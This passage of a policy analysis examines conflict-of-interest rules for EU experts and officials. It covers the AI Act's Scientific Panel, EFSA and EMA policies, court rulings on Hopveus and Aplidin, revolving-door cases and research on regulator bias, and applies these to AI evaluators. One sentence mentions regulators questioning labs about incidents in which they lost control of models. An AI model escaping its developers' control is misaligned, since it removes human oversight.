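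Some experts do not know about an interest they ought to declare. A professor, for example, may not know which companies fund a neighbouring department. A researcher also has a reason to please a company if she hopes it will renew her grant or hire her in two years. EMA requires its experts to report an intention to join a company, but this does not cover a hope of being hired.

Lab donors' money can also reach researchers indirectly. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that a United Nations panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. If a donor funds both a lab and a researcher's institute, the researcher can truthfully declare that she has never taken money from a lab. A form that covers only companies would not reveal this tie, whose importance depends on whether the donor still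 has a stake in the lab's success.

Nor does a form record friendships, admiration or the shared outlook that Kwak called cultural capture.

### The Scientific Panel's rules

The EU's AI Office gets outside advice from a Scientific Panel of 60 experts. According to *Article 68 Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant part of the AI Act, members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and must work impartially and objectively. They must publicly declare their interests, and the AI Office must actively manage conflicts.

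Under Article 10 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a member may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider during the two-year term. The article also refers to effects on the member's independence, which suggests that trivial contracts do not count. Some limit like this is necessary, because anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription has a contract with a provider.

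Applicants had to complete the form in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). It covers the following:

- jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts, advisory boards and research support in the past five years;
- current investments worth more than 10,000 euros in one company, or carrying at least 5 percent of its votes;
- patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect;
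- expert testimony, and positions in which the applicant defended an opinion on AI;
- relevant interests of a spouse, parent or child, and anything else that might cast doubt on the applicant's independence.

In some respects this goes further than the agencies' rules. The five-year period is longer than EFSA's or EMA's cooling-off period, and the question about defending an opinion concerns the intellectual commitments that Corporate Europe Observatory left out of its count. But these rules only require disclosure. The European Commission tells applicants that a declared interest is not necessarily a conflict, and EFSA built its system on the same principle. Officials examine the answers and check them against public information such as publications. If they find a conflict, they can reject the applicant, exclude her from certain meetings or drafting work, or require her to abstain from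 a vote.

Neither the regulation nor the call specifies which interest leads to which restriction. They set no percentage limit on research funding and no cooling-off period, so a person could apply the day after leaving a lab. Article 10 does not automatically disqualify shareholders, although the Commission could decide that a large holding in a lab was incompatible with independence. Members have to update their forms when their circumstances change, but not every year as at EMA, and the regulation does not provide for sample checks. The panel's rules of procedure could fill some of these gaps. Members adopt those rules in agreement with a secretariat that the AI Office helps to run.

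The ban does not cover a contract between a lab and a member's employer. Article 10 refers to the expert's own employment and contracts, so someone whose institute tests models for a lab can sit on the panel as long as she has no agreement with the lab herself. She still has to disclose the institute's contract so that the Commission can weigh it. Applicants must declare support that their "research entity" has received, and a testing fee that does not count as support would still fall under the question about anything else that might cast doubt on their independence.

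That is a significant gap, because an institute that depends on a lab's business can put pressure on its staff even if they have no agreement with the lab themselves. The AI Office takes this problem seriously when it deals with organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a planned system for scoring the outside bodies that test the most capable models on whether they are free of a lab's managerial, financial or operational influence. But an institute could score badly while its employees advised the AI Office as independent experts.

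### The 60 members

The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). It could choose no more than three nationals of any EU country, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and had to choose at least one from each if suitable candidates applied. The members proposed Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The Commission publishes the members' biographies and declarations together. It says most of them work in academia and the rest in independent research, civil society or bodies linked to the public sector. Ten belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, according to ELLIS (2026).

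The Commission's page on the panel does not give the number of members with ties to labs, but at least three have worked for one: Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI, and Karl Tuyls at Google DeepMind. At least two come from organisations that have tested OpenAI's models before release. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. None of these ties breaks the panel's rules.

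Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, about 19 months before his appointment. A two-year wait like EFSA's would have kept him off the panel in June 2026, and the AI Office would have lost an adviser who had seen firsthand how a lab prepares for more capable models. Whether the wait would have been worth losing his advice depends on how many other people could have told the office the same things, and there cannot be many.

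Members' ties to labs matter because the panel has begun dealing with individual companies. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members contributed questions to formal requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026. The requests concerned incidents in which the companies had lost control of models. A member with a stake in either company could have helped it by leaving out an awkward question, and nobody outside the panel would have noticed.

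The regulation limits what any one member can do. A formal alert to the AI Office about a dangerous model needs a majority of the panel, or 31 votes if every seat is filled. A member who wants the Commission to demand information from a lab needs the support of a third of the panel. Individual members can have more influence over drafting. For each task the Commission can appoint one rapporteur and two contributors, and those three people decide what the others see first. The Commission has to consider possible conflicts of interest when it chooses them.

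The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argued against this kind of management in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the Commission. It said AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly, so the Commission could not manage conflicts of interest and would have to keep experts who had them off the panel. If the Commission ran short of experts without conflicts, it could put the others on the advisory forum, a separate body in which industry has seats.

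Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, pointed out in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that leading experts often have grants or testing contracts from industry, and found this acceptable if the group as a whole is impartial.

ICCL was confident that the Commission could easily find excellent academics without conflicts, since European governments fund so many. That is plausible for law, ethics or statistics, but less so for testing the newest models for dangerous abilities, which few people have done without a lab's cooperation. Zenner's standard also has a weakness, because balance across a group of 60 does not help much if the three people who draft an opinion all lean the same way. A panel of this size can usually find three members with no tie to the lab in question, so strict recusal from individual tasks is more practical than banning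 everyone with a tie or trusting the group to balance itself.

### One researcher under three sets of rules

An invented case shows how the three systems differ. Dr Maas is a university researcher who finished a consultancy for lab A 18 months ago. Lab B provides 20 percent of her research budget, and she has no other private funding. Her university tests models for lab C under a contract she did not sign. The table applies the EFSA and EMA rules as if the labs were food or drug companies and all her work fell within the panel's field.

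| | EFSA | EMA | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past consultancy for A | Bars her for another six months | Restricts her for another 18 months | Must declare it; no bar |
| Research money from B | No conflict, since it is under 25 percent | Depends on what the money pays for, not on the percentage | Must declare it; a bar only if she has her own contract with B |
| University's contract with C | No bar, unless C's money enters her research budget | Depends on whether she works on C's product | Must declare it; no automatic bar |
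| Likely outcome | Excluded now, admitted in six months | Admitted, but recused from some assessments | Eligible now, with any restrictions up to the Commission |

EFSA is the strictest of the three today but could be the most lenient in six months, when it would consider her free of conflict even though B still paid for a fifth of her research. A little more private funding could still exclude her, however. Suppose her budget is 100,000 euros, including 20,000 from B, and the university then passes on 7,000 euros of C's fee to her group. If EFSA counted that money as research funding, the private share of her budget would rise to just over 25 percent and she could not join at all.

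At EMA, the restrictions on Maas would depend on what B's money was for. A general grant to her university would be an indirect interest and might restrict her very little. If B were paying for work on its own product, she would have a direct interest, and EMA would keep her away from that product and from others for the same disease. The restriction on competing products is hard to transfer to AI, because the leading labs' general-purpose models all compete with one another, whereas medicines for heart failure do not compete with medicines for cancer. If the AI Office copied the rule literally, Maas could not work on any of the leading labs' models, but if it recused her only from B's, she could still assess B's competitors.

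Maas could join the Scientific Panel immediately. The Commission and anyone who read her declaration would know about all three ties, but the regulation has no rule on whether she should help draft questions to lab B. Without clear criteria like those the Court of Auditors urged EFSA to adopt in 2012, the Commission could recuse Maas and let a colleague with the same ties continue, and neither of them could point to a rule the Commission had broken.

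## What EU courts require of experts, and what strict rules cost

Even if the Commission broke none of the panel's own rules by treating Dr Maas and her colleague differently, it could still breach the more general duty in Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives people and companies the right to have EU institutions and agencies handle their affairs impartially. The EU's courts divide this duty into two parts. Subjective impartiality means the people handling a case have no actual prejudice. Objective impartiality means the institution offers "sufficient guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt as to any bias", as the Court of Justice of the EU put it in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024).

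When a company complains that an expert lacked objective impartiality, the courts look at the expert's circumstances and do not require proof of bias. If they did require it, almost no complaint could succeed, because expert groups deliberate in confidence and nobody can work out afterwards how much influence one member had. Agencies collect declarations of interest for the same reason.

The Court of Justice of the EU also rejected EFSA's and EASA's defence that a group reaches its conclusions together. It held that a collective opinion does not cancel the influence of a member with a conflict of interest, or the doubts that her presence raises. It also does not matter that she was an ordinary member and did not lead the group.

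Not every tie to industry creates a legitimate doubt. EMA also has a legal duty to provide the best possible scientific advice, and the Court gives it broad discretion to decide which interests disqualify an expert. Two rulings less than nine months apart showed the extent of that discretion.

### Pharma Mar and the university hospital

The Spanish company Pharma Mar developed Aplidin to treat multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. In December 2017 EMA's committee recommended refusing the drug because the company had not sufficiently shown that it was safe and effective. Pharma Mar asked the committee to re-examine its opinion and consult a scientific advisory group, a body of outside specialists. The oncology group met on 7 March 2018, with eleven experts and two patient representatives. The committee confirmed its opinion two weeks later, and the Commission refused the drug in July.

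Pharma Mar sued, objecting to two professors in the group who worked at the same university hospital. The hospital controlled a cell therapy centre that counted as a drug company under EMA's rules. Pharma Mar said the centre was helping to develop a rival to Aplidin. One professor had chaired the meeting, and the other had declared that he was involved in developing rival products.

The General Court, which hears such cases first, annulled the refusal in October 2020. It reasoned that a hospital that controls a drug company is itself a drug company, and EMA's rules generally exclude drug company employees. It also relied on the second professor's work on rival products. The Commission did not appeal, but Germany and Estonia did, with support from EMA and the Netherlands.

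They won at the Court of Justice of the EU, whose *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 22 June 2023* (2023) found that EMA's policy exempted research organisations, including university hospitals, from its definition of a drug company. EMA had explained that many of these hospitals run a small unit to make medicines that spoil quickly or that use a patient's own biological material. On the General Court's reading, everyone employed by such a hospital worked for a drug company. At Estonia's only university hospital, in Tartu, four of the 4,656 employees made medicines. At the Charité in Berlin, at most 100 of the 20,900 employees worked in its commercial manufacturing units.

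The Court of Justice of the EU concluded that excluding them all could create a shortage of experts in some fields, particularly rare-disease medicines. EMA still had to exclude anyone who worked for the manufacturing unit itself or collaborated with it. The Court did not decide whether the second professor's work on rival products was a problem, and sent the case back to the General Court.

### D & A Pharma and the rival's investigator

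The question the Court had left open arose again in a case about Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence from the French company D & A Pharma. EMA's committee recommended refusing authorisation in October 2019. The company asked for a re-examination and wanted the committee to consult EMA's standing advisory group on psychiatry. The committee instead set up a temporary group of experts, ended that group's work before it reached an opinion, and then set up another. The committee recommended refusal again in April 2020, and the Commission refused to authorise the drug in July.

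One member of the second group was a consultant for the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen. Another was the principal investigator in a late-stage European trial of AD 04, a different drug for alcohol dependence. The General Court saw no conflict of interest and dismissed D & A Pharma's case in 2022. It held that the two drugs were not rivals, because AD 04 was for people who wanted to drink less and Hopveus was for people who wanted to stop. It added that even if they were rivals, EMA's policy restricted an investigator only when the group was assessing his own drug. The court also relied on the company's failure to identify anything either expert had said that showed bias.

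The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this reasoning on 14 March 2024. It said the General Court should have asked whether doctors and patients could treat the two drugs as alternatives, since a doctor might move a patient from one to the other as the patient's drinking changed. An expert who is running a company's trial or advising it on a drug cannot help to assess a rival product at the same time, because the company could profit if the rival were refused. The Court accepted that the need for good advice could justify relaxing the impartiality requirement somewhat, but EMA could not settle for inadequate restrictions "on the pretext of wishing to maximise the number of experts available".

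The Court set aside the General Court's judgment because of these errors, but it annulled the refusal of Hopveus for a different reason. EMA had promised in published guidance that its committee would consult the relevant standing group whenever an applicant asked in good time and gave reasons. D & A Pharma had done both, and the committee had not shown that alcohol dependence fell mainly outside psychiatry.

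The judges therefore corrected the test for a conflict of interest but did not apply it to the two experts. The summary in the Court of Justice of the EU's 2024 press release, *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products*, goes further than the judgment by stating that a member of the group had a conflict.

The Court ruled for the company but did not decide whether Hopveus works. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had doubted the design and analysis of the company's studies, according to the NHS's *European CHMP confirms recommendation to refuse marketing authorisation for sodium oxybate (Hopveus)*. The ruling did not give the company approval, and the Commission returned the matter to EMA, according to EMA's *Hopveus*.

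### Experts who are too hard on a company

In both cases the company complained that experts with ties to its competitors had a reason to be hard on it. Parliament and campaigners have mostly worried about experts who go easy on industry. Objective impartiality covers both kinds of bias, but lawsuits by applicants mainly reveal bias against the applicant, since a company that wins approval has no reason to complain about a friendly expert. The court record therefore cannot show which kind is more common.

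The second ruling also led the European Commission to withdraw its refusal of Aplidin. The reason given in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 28.6.2024 revoking Decision C(2018) 4831 (final)* (2024) was that an expert involved in developing a rival drug had taken part, as EMA's rules then allowed. The Commission withdrew the refusal before the General Court had ruled again, which Investigate Europe considered exceptional. The General Court then closed the case and ordered the Commission to pay the costs, European Biotechnology reported.

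The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reassessed Aplidin and again recommended refusal. In the main trial, adding Aplidin to a standard drug extended the time patients lived without their disease getting worse by only about a month, and severe side effects were more common. Pharma Mar requested another re-examination but withdrew its application on 23 July 2025, seven years after the original refusal. According to EMA's *Withdrawal of application for the marketing authorisation of Aplidin (plitidepsin)* (2025), the company cited a change in marketing strategy.

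The expert with the rival product probably did not decide the outcome. EMA's committee had recommended refusal before the advisory group met, and recommended it again after EMA reopened the procedure because of him. But the Commission had to withdraw a decision that may have been scientifically correct.

### The repeated lecanemab review

On 11 March 2024, three days before the Hopveus ruling, EMA's neurology advisory group met to discuss lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug from Eisai and Biogen. EMA then annulled the group's advice because of the ruling's implications for the agency's rules on experts' interests. Alzheimer Europe, a federation of patient associations, reported that the decision had nothing to do with the drug. Pink Sheet's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* reports that a hearing planned for 19 March, where Eisai was to answer the committee's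 questions, did not take place.

The other dates come mainly from the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March | The advisory group meets |
| 14 March | The Court rules on Hopveus |
| 19 March | Planned date of the company's hearing |
| 21 March | EMA's committee agrees a second list of open questions for the company |
| 28 May | The company answers them |
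| 17 June | The advisory group meets again |
| 25 June | The company has its hearing |
| 25 July | The committee recommends refusal |
| 14 November | After a re-examination, the committee recommends approval |

The second advisory meeting came 14 weeks after the first, and the hearing was held 14 weeks late. The ruling may explain only part of this delay, because the company spent almost ten of those weeks answering the second list of questions, which the committee might have sent anyway. The decision on lecanemab was then delayed into 2025 for a reason unrelated to the experts. Alzheimer Europe reported that a committee of member states gave no opinion on the approval, and the decision went back to the Commission.

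EMA also repeated part of its review of Syfovre, a treatment for an eye disease that destroys part of the retina. Its maker, Apellis (2024), announced in April that EMA had returned the application to the last phase of the initial assessment because of the ruling. EMA's committee had already opposed the drug in January, according to pharmaphorum's *Apellis will appeal CHMP’s rejection of pegcetacoplan*. It opposed the drug again in June and September, and EMA's *Syfovre* dates the final refusal to 16 December 2024.

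Repeating the review therefore didn't change the result for Aplidin or Syfovre. No comparison is possible for lecanemab, because EMA discarded the first group's advice before the committee could use it. These cases are too few to show that conflicts of interest rarely matter, but they do show that EMA may have to repeat months of work if it finds a conflict after a meeting, when finding it beforehand would have meant losing only one expert. A week after the ruling, EMA's executive director told the board that the agency's independence policies would be affected, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Minutes of the 123rd meeting of the Management Board* (2024). The revised policy followed in 2025.

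### How small the pool of experts is

Agencies say that strict rules also deprive them of expertise, especially in small fields such as rare diseases. The staff figures from Tartu and Berlin show how many people a badly drawn definition can exclude. Most of those people had no personal tie to a drug company, and the figures don't show how many specialists EMA would have left if it excluded only those who did.

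EFSA rejected a five-year cooling-off period in 2017. The Greens/EFA's *We want to get rid of conflict of interests in the EU* (2017), a statement by a group in the European Parliament, quotes the agency as saying that it would lose "roughly double" the expertise with five years that it lost with two. A longer wait was bound to exclude more people, but the effect on panels depends on how many the two-year rule already excluded, which the quoted estimate doesn't give. If that rule excluded 5 percent of suitable candidates, a five-year rule would exclude about 10 percent, which most panels could probably bear. If it excluded 20 percent, the longer wait would exclude about 40 percent, and some panels might struggle to fill their seats.

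More recently, the Commission held a public consultation between January and April 2025 for its evaluation of EFSA. Respondents said conflict-of-interest policies were narrowing the pool of unbiased experts, and named this among the most significant challenges for EFSA's future, according to Food Safety News' *EFSA’s biological hazards work backed in survey*. But 59 of the 188 responses came from industry, which would gain from looser rules, and it is unclear from the article how many respondents raised the point. The concern is not confined to companies, though, as EUPHA, a European public health association, also named expert recruitment as a continuing difficulty in its submission.

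A shrinking pool of experts would matter most if it made EFSA's assessments worse, but the consultation gives little sign of that. In biological hazards, one of EFSA's best-rated fields, 86 percent of respondents called its expertise excellent or good. Strict rules also have benefits. According to EFSA, the consultants who reviewed its independence policy in 2023 found that the policy had improved the agency's reputation.

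In reply to EFSA's argument, the Greens/EFA group asked why so few scientists can say that they have taken no industry money in the past two years. It blamed research policy for making scientists dependent on joint public and private funding, and called for more purely public money. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the shortage of independent experts as fixed, because governments that push researchers into partnerships with companies should expect to find fewer people free to judge those companies' products.

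The group's argument is less help to an agency that has to fill a panel this year, because EFSA does not set research budgets and specialists take years to train. More public money would also do little for some rare diseases, where a doctor who wants to try a new treatment may have to join the trial of the company that owns it. The argument supports a change in research funding more than an immediate five-year wait.

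### An evaluator with ties to a rival lab

Neither ruling concerned AI, so what they mean for model evaluators has to be inferred. The duty of objective impartiality binds every EU institution and agency, including the AI Office as part of the Commission, but not AISI or CAISI, which are outside EU law.

Suppose the AI Office orders lab A to restrict a model, relying partly on the work of a Scientific Panel member who owns shares in lab B. Lab A could ask the EU courts to annul the order, arguing that she stood to gain from a harsh finding. It would not need to show that she had written or said anything unfair, and the Commission could not defend itself by pointing to the other 59 members. The lab could probably make the same argument about an outside tester the Commission had appointed. D & A Pharma could sue only the Commission, but the courts still examined how EMA had chosen its experts,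 because the Commission had relied on EMA's opinion.

A lab would have a fairly strong argument that its competitors' models are rival products. Under its policy at the time, EMA assumed that when many drugs treat the same condition, competition dilutes any one expert's interest. That assumption would not fit AI, where there are only a few leading labs and their general-purpose models all compete.

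The rulings give less guidance on other ties. The expert in the Hopveus case was working on the rival drug at the time, so the judgment does not settle how long someone remains suspect after leaving a rival lab. Dr Maas's university tests models for lab C, and Pharma Mar suggests that an employer's contract need not disqualify staff who have no part in it. But the Court relied on an exemption in EMA's policy for research organisations, and the regulation on the Scientific Panel has no equivalent.

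If the AI Office adopted clear criteria for recusal, it would have to follow them. The Commission lost the Hopveus case because EMA had departed from its own published guidance. Vague criteria would not protect the office either, because the Charter applies regardless of the office's rules.

A successful challenge could also be worth more to a lab than to a drug company. Hopveus and Aplidin still lacked approval after their makers won in court, so they stayed off the market. An AI model will often be on sale already when the AI Office acts, so if a court annulled a restriction, the lab could again sell the model without that restriction while the office repeated its work. Even a 14-week delay would matter for a model the lab may replace within a year. The AI Office therefore has good reason to check its experts for ties to a lab's competitors before an evaluation begins.

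## People who move between labs and evaluators

The experts in the Aplidin and Hopveus cases advised EMA while they worked elsewhere. An evaluator's own staff give up outside work when they join, but most will eventually need another job. An engineer who joins a government evaluator from a lab may arrive with ties to industry and form new ones when she starts to think about leaving.

### Four sources of bias

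Suppose an engineer spent four years at lab A and now leads the evaluator's cyber tests. Loyalty to her old colleagues might make her go easy on lab A's models, though that loyalty probably weakens as the people she knew leave the lab. If she left after a quarrel, she may judge the models too harshly.

An evaluator who still owns shares in her former lab has a reason to be harsh on its rivals as well as lenient on the lab itself. This interest lasts until she sells the shares, and it grows if the lab does well.

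An evaluator who hopes for a future job at a lab could be lenient towards any lab that might hire her, including labs where she has never worked. This hope is likely to be strongest near the end of her contract, and it will not appear on her CV.

She may also have absorbed lab A's outlook, an influence that Kwak called cultural capture. If everyone there thought a certain risk was far-fetched, she may not test for it. Barring her from evaluating lab A's models would not help, because she would overlook the risk in every lab's models.

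Each of these needs a different remedy. An evaluator can bar her from evaluating lab A's models, make her sell her shares and restrict what she does after she leaves. It can do little about a shared outlook except hire people with other backgrounds.

### How Article 16 works

The European Union's Staff Regulations bind the staff of both the AI Office and the agencies. Before hiring someone, an institution must ask about conflicts of interest on a special form. An official may not deal with a matter in which she has a personal interest that could impair her independence. She also may not keep or acquire a stake in a company under her institution's authority that is large enough to impair her independence.

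Article 16 requires her to tell her former institution about any job, paid or unpaid, that she intends to take within two years of leaving. The institution may forbid the job or attach conditions only if the job relates to her work in her last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests.

Under Article 16, a former official can therefore start a new job at once if her institution does not object, so the article does not impose a cooling-off period. For senior officials only, the institution must in principle ban them for 12 months from lobbying former colleagues on matters they were responsible for in their last three years. At EFSA, only the executive director counts as senior, according to its annual report.

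Three well-known cases show how agencies used these powers, or failed to.

### Suzy Renckens and Syngenta

Suzy Renckens ran EFSA's unit on genetically modified organisms for five years, until her contract ended on 31 March 2008. On 15 May she joined Syngenta, a Swiss company that sells genetically modified crops, as head of biotech regulatory affairs for Europe, Africa and the Middle East. FoodNavigator's *Case closed?* names her, which the official documents do not.

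Four days after starting her new job, Renckens emailed her former colleagues and the members of EFSA's panel on genetically modified organisms. She told them she would be "among those asking about progress on specific files". EFSA's rules required her to submit an application form describing her old and new duties before she took the job. EFSA did not follow this up until a German non-profit asked about the move in November 2009, 18 months later. By then she had attended meetings with EFSA as part of a biotechnology industry delegation.

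The non-profit complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. EFSA argued that Renckens had only managed the secretariat and had no say in the panel's opinions or the decisions that followed. It also maintained that it had assessed the move and found no conflict of interest.

The Ombudsman accepted that this conclusion might be right, but EFSA could not produce any record of the assessment. He also thought EFSA had asked too narrow a question and should have compared the former unit head's old tasks with her new ones, because someone who has run a unit for five years knows how its panel works even without a vote on it. The European Ombudsman's draft recommendations of December 2011 called on EFSA to admit that it had broken its own procedures.

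EFSA (2011) replied that it had greatly strengthened its procedures since 2008 and would have acted on any evidence that its former employee had breached her duties. In his final decision, the Ombudsman found that EFSA had improved how it would handle future cases but had still not properly acknowledged its failure in this one.

The Ombudsman examined EFSA's conduct, not Renckens's, so his inquiry is no evidence that she favoured Syngenta while at the agency. His most useful finding was that a serving official who negotiates with a company her agency oversees already has a conflict of interest. He said EFSA should require staff to disclose such talks. EFSA adopted a disclosure rule, but he thought it defined the possible conflicts too narrowly.

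### Thomas Lönngren's consultancy

Thomas Lönngren was executive director of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) until the end of 2010. On 28 December he wrote to tell the agency that he would be starting a consultancy and joining company boards. The chair of EMA's management board replied two weeks later that the agency had no objections, given Lönngren's assurances that there was no conflict of interest (EMA, *Your letter re. future employment intentions*, 2011).

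In February Lönngren sent a list of his activities. He had signed a contract on 17 January to give strategic advice to NDA, a consultancy that helps drug companies through the approval process. He had also joined the board of an Australian biotechnology company and was working with a health care venture capital firm.

The board of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) now took a stricter line. Its *Decision of the Management Board under Article 16 of the Staff Regulations* (17 March 2011) allowed these activities but attached conditions for two years from Lönngren's departure. He could not manage or advise a pharmaceutical company, give any company advice about products within EMA's remit, or contact EMA's staff or committee members as part of his new work.

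These were substantial limits, but they came two months after the NDA contract. The board had approved his plans in January, before it knew who his clients were.

In December 2011, it emerged that Lönngren had become a director of his new consultancy on 10 November 2010, while he still ran EMA, according to company records described in *Lobby groups call for closure of “revolving door” between drug regulators*, a BMJ news report. ALTER-EU (2011), a coalition that campaigns for tighter lobbying rules, argued that the conditions might not be enough because NDA's clients could still benefit from his contacts and knowledge. Lönngren told the group that he had sought EMA's advice before setting up the firm and that it began operating only after he left the agency.

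Registering a company is not the same as taking clients, and nothing in these documents shows that he made any decision at EMA with the consultancy in mind. The case is better evidence of a weakness in the procedure, because under Article 16, people are asked about their plans as they leave, when those plans may already be months old.

### Adam Farkas and the banking lobby

The European Banking Authority (EBA) sets rules for banks and tests whether they could survive a crisis. Adam Farkas had been its executive director since 2011. On 18 April 2019, a recruitment firm approached him about becoming chief executive of the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which lobbies for large banks. He had interviews between May and July and received an offer on 29 July. He told the EBA's chair on 1 August.

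Farkas kept all his duties for those three and a half months, according to the European Ombudsman's recommendation on the case. He worked on how the EU should apply new international standards for bank capital, which matter greatly to AFME's members. In July he agreed to circulate AFME position papers inside the EBA, although the EBA said no further emails followed.

The EBA approved the move in September with stricter conditions than Article 16 requires. Farkas could not lobby EBA staff for two years after joining AFME, and for 18 months after leaving the EBA he could not help AFME on subjects he had recently worked on. He spent his last three months at the EBA on paid leave and started at AFME on 1 February 2020.

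Emily O'Reilly, then Ombudsman, decided in May 2020 that the EBA should have forbidden the move. She thought nobody could enforce the conditions, because the EBA could not tell whether Farkas was advising AFME's lobbyists behind the scenes, and he could not forget the confidential information he had learned. She concluded that if this move did not justify a ban, no move would. She also criticised the EBA for leaving him with access to confidential information until 23 September, 53 days after he announced his plans. *EBA risked perpetuating one of the core regulatory problems* (Banks, 2020) quotes her as saying that public authorities must not become "proxy recruiters for the industries they are regulating".

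The EBA had argued that a ban would interfere with Farkas's right to work. The campaigners who had filed the complaint replied that it would have closed only one job to him. Their reply is persuasive in the case of an agency head, who has many other options, but less so for a specialist whose skills only a few companies want.

The ruling could not undo the move, because the EBA had already authorised it. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Banking Authority (EBA) handled the move of its former executive director* (2020), the EBA accepted the recommendations for the future. It said it intended to forbid some moves by senior staff, and it adopted a policy of cutting off employees' access to confidential information once it knows they are leaving for the private sector.

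Neither change covers the months when someone is interviewing for another job. O'Reilly acknowledged that telling an employer about a job search is awkward, and she suggested only that the EBA write guidance for senior staff. The EMA goes further with its outside experts, who must report even an intention to join a company.

### Seventeen applications and no restrictions

In 2025 EFSA handled 17 applications under Article 16 from six former staff. Five of the applications were for private-sector work, and two of the 17 overlapped with EFSA's own tasks. EFSA imposed no restrictions because it found no conflict of interest.

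The European Medicines Agency was stricter that year and reports attaching restrictions to four of the 13 applications it received. Its usual conditions include a six- to 12-month ban on contacting individual colleagues about past work and a ban on handling the medicines the person had assessed.

EFSA had only two overlapping applications, so it may have had nothing to restrict, and the lack of restrictions does not show that it is lax. Many notifications are also trivial, because Article 16 covers even unpaid and occasional work. For example, Bernhard Url, who was EFSA's executive director for part of the period in which it tightened its expert rules, left in August 2025 and that October reported a plan to speak at a university debate.

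A more serious limitation is that the figures count only the jobs people report, and they don't measure whether former staff obey the conditions. The European Ombudsman examined how EU agencies handle such moves and found that they differed widely in how they dealt with late notifications, restrictions and monitoring. The inquiry covered 54 cases at 15 agencies, only four of which checked whether former staff complied, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. Anjinho (2026), O'Reilly's successor, sent agencies good practice guidelines in April 2026 and said she would apply them to future complaints.

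Agencies can do more about people who arrive from industry than about those who leave for it, because they still employ the new arrivals. In 2025 the European Food Safety Authority took precautions with six candidates for staff posts. Its standard measures keep new staff away from projects linked to their former employer, including any scientific work they produced there. A model evaluator taking the same approach would keep an engineer from reviewing a safety report she had helped write at her former lab.

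### What researchers have measured

None of the three cases proves that an official favoured a future employer. To detect favouritism, researchers need many similar decisions by the same person and some way to tell what an unbiased person would have decided, both of which are available for patents and credit ratings.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied examiners at the US patent office in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Examiners who leave often join the law firms that file applications for inventors, so the researchers could compare how an examiner treated her future employer and other firms. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, which suggests that the prospect of a job matters even without an offer. The extra patents also seem to have been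 weaker, since later inventors cited them less.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, studies credit analysts who leave rating agencies to join companies they have rated. Rating agencies grade how likely a company is to repay its debts. The paper compares the analysts' ratings with a benchmark, other agencies' ratings of the same company.

Suppose two agencies normally give a company the same grade, but in the year before an analyst at the first agency joins the company, her agency's grade rises half a step above the other's. If the company had become safer, both grades should have risen. If her agency had become more generous in general, a gap should have opened for other companies too. Favouritism is the most likely explanation if the gap appears only for her future employer.

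The researchers found this pattern. Analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers before they moved, but not to the other companies they rated.

Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) takes a more favourable view of such moves. She followed the careers of analysts who rated securities built from bundles of loans, and found that the more accurate analysts were more likely to get jobs at the investment banks that sold these securities. Ratings also became more accurate when banks were more likely to hire. Analysts may try to impress banks by rating accurately, since banks want people who can judge risk.

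David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used public CVs to trace the careers of US bank regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense than when it was slack, the opposite of what would be expected if banks were rewarding leniency with jobs. The researchers thought this fitted a "schooling" explanation, in which banks hire regulators for their knowledge of the rules.

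This is weaker evidence about favours than the other studies, because it concerns the total number of people changing jobs. A regulator could go easy on one bank without affecting the totals. The schooling explanation also implies a bias, since regulators who sell their knowledge of the rules gain if the rules are complicated.

### Reconciling the results

The findings conflict less than they seem to. Kempf found improved accuracy except on the small share of securities that came from an analyst's own future employer, and those are where the Cornaggias and Xia found inflated ratings. Together, the two studies suggest that the chance of an industry job can make people better at most of their work but worse at assessing the company they are about to join. The patent study is less reassuring because the leniency it found extended to other possible employers.

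A general ban on industry jobs would therefore be a poor remedy, because it would put off recruits and remove the incentive to do good work along with the incentive to do favours. It makes more sense to take people off a company's files as soon as they start talking to it about a job, and to review their recent decisions about it after they leave. Farkas would have had to step back in April 2019 instead of August.

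Applying this to AI evaluators requires some caution because no comparable study of them exists. There are few labs, so the exception in Kempf's data could cover a large part of an evaluator's work. An analyst may rate securities from many banks. If an evaluator tests models from only five labs, a tester in talks with one of them may have to give up a fifth of her work. If she is hoping for an offer from any of the five, recusal cannot help.

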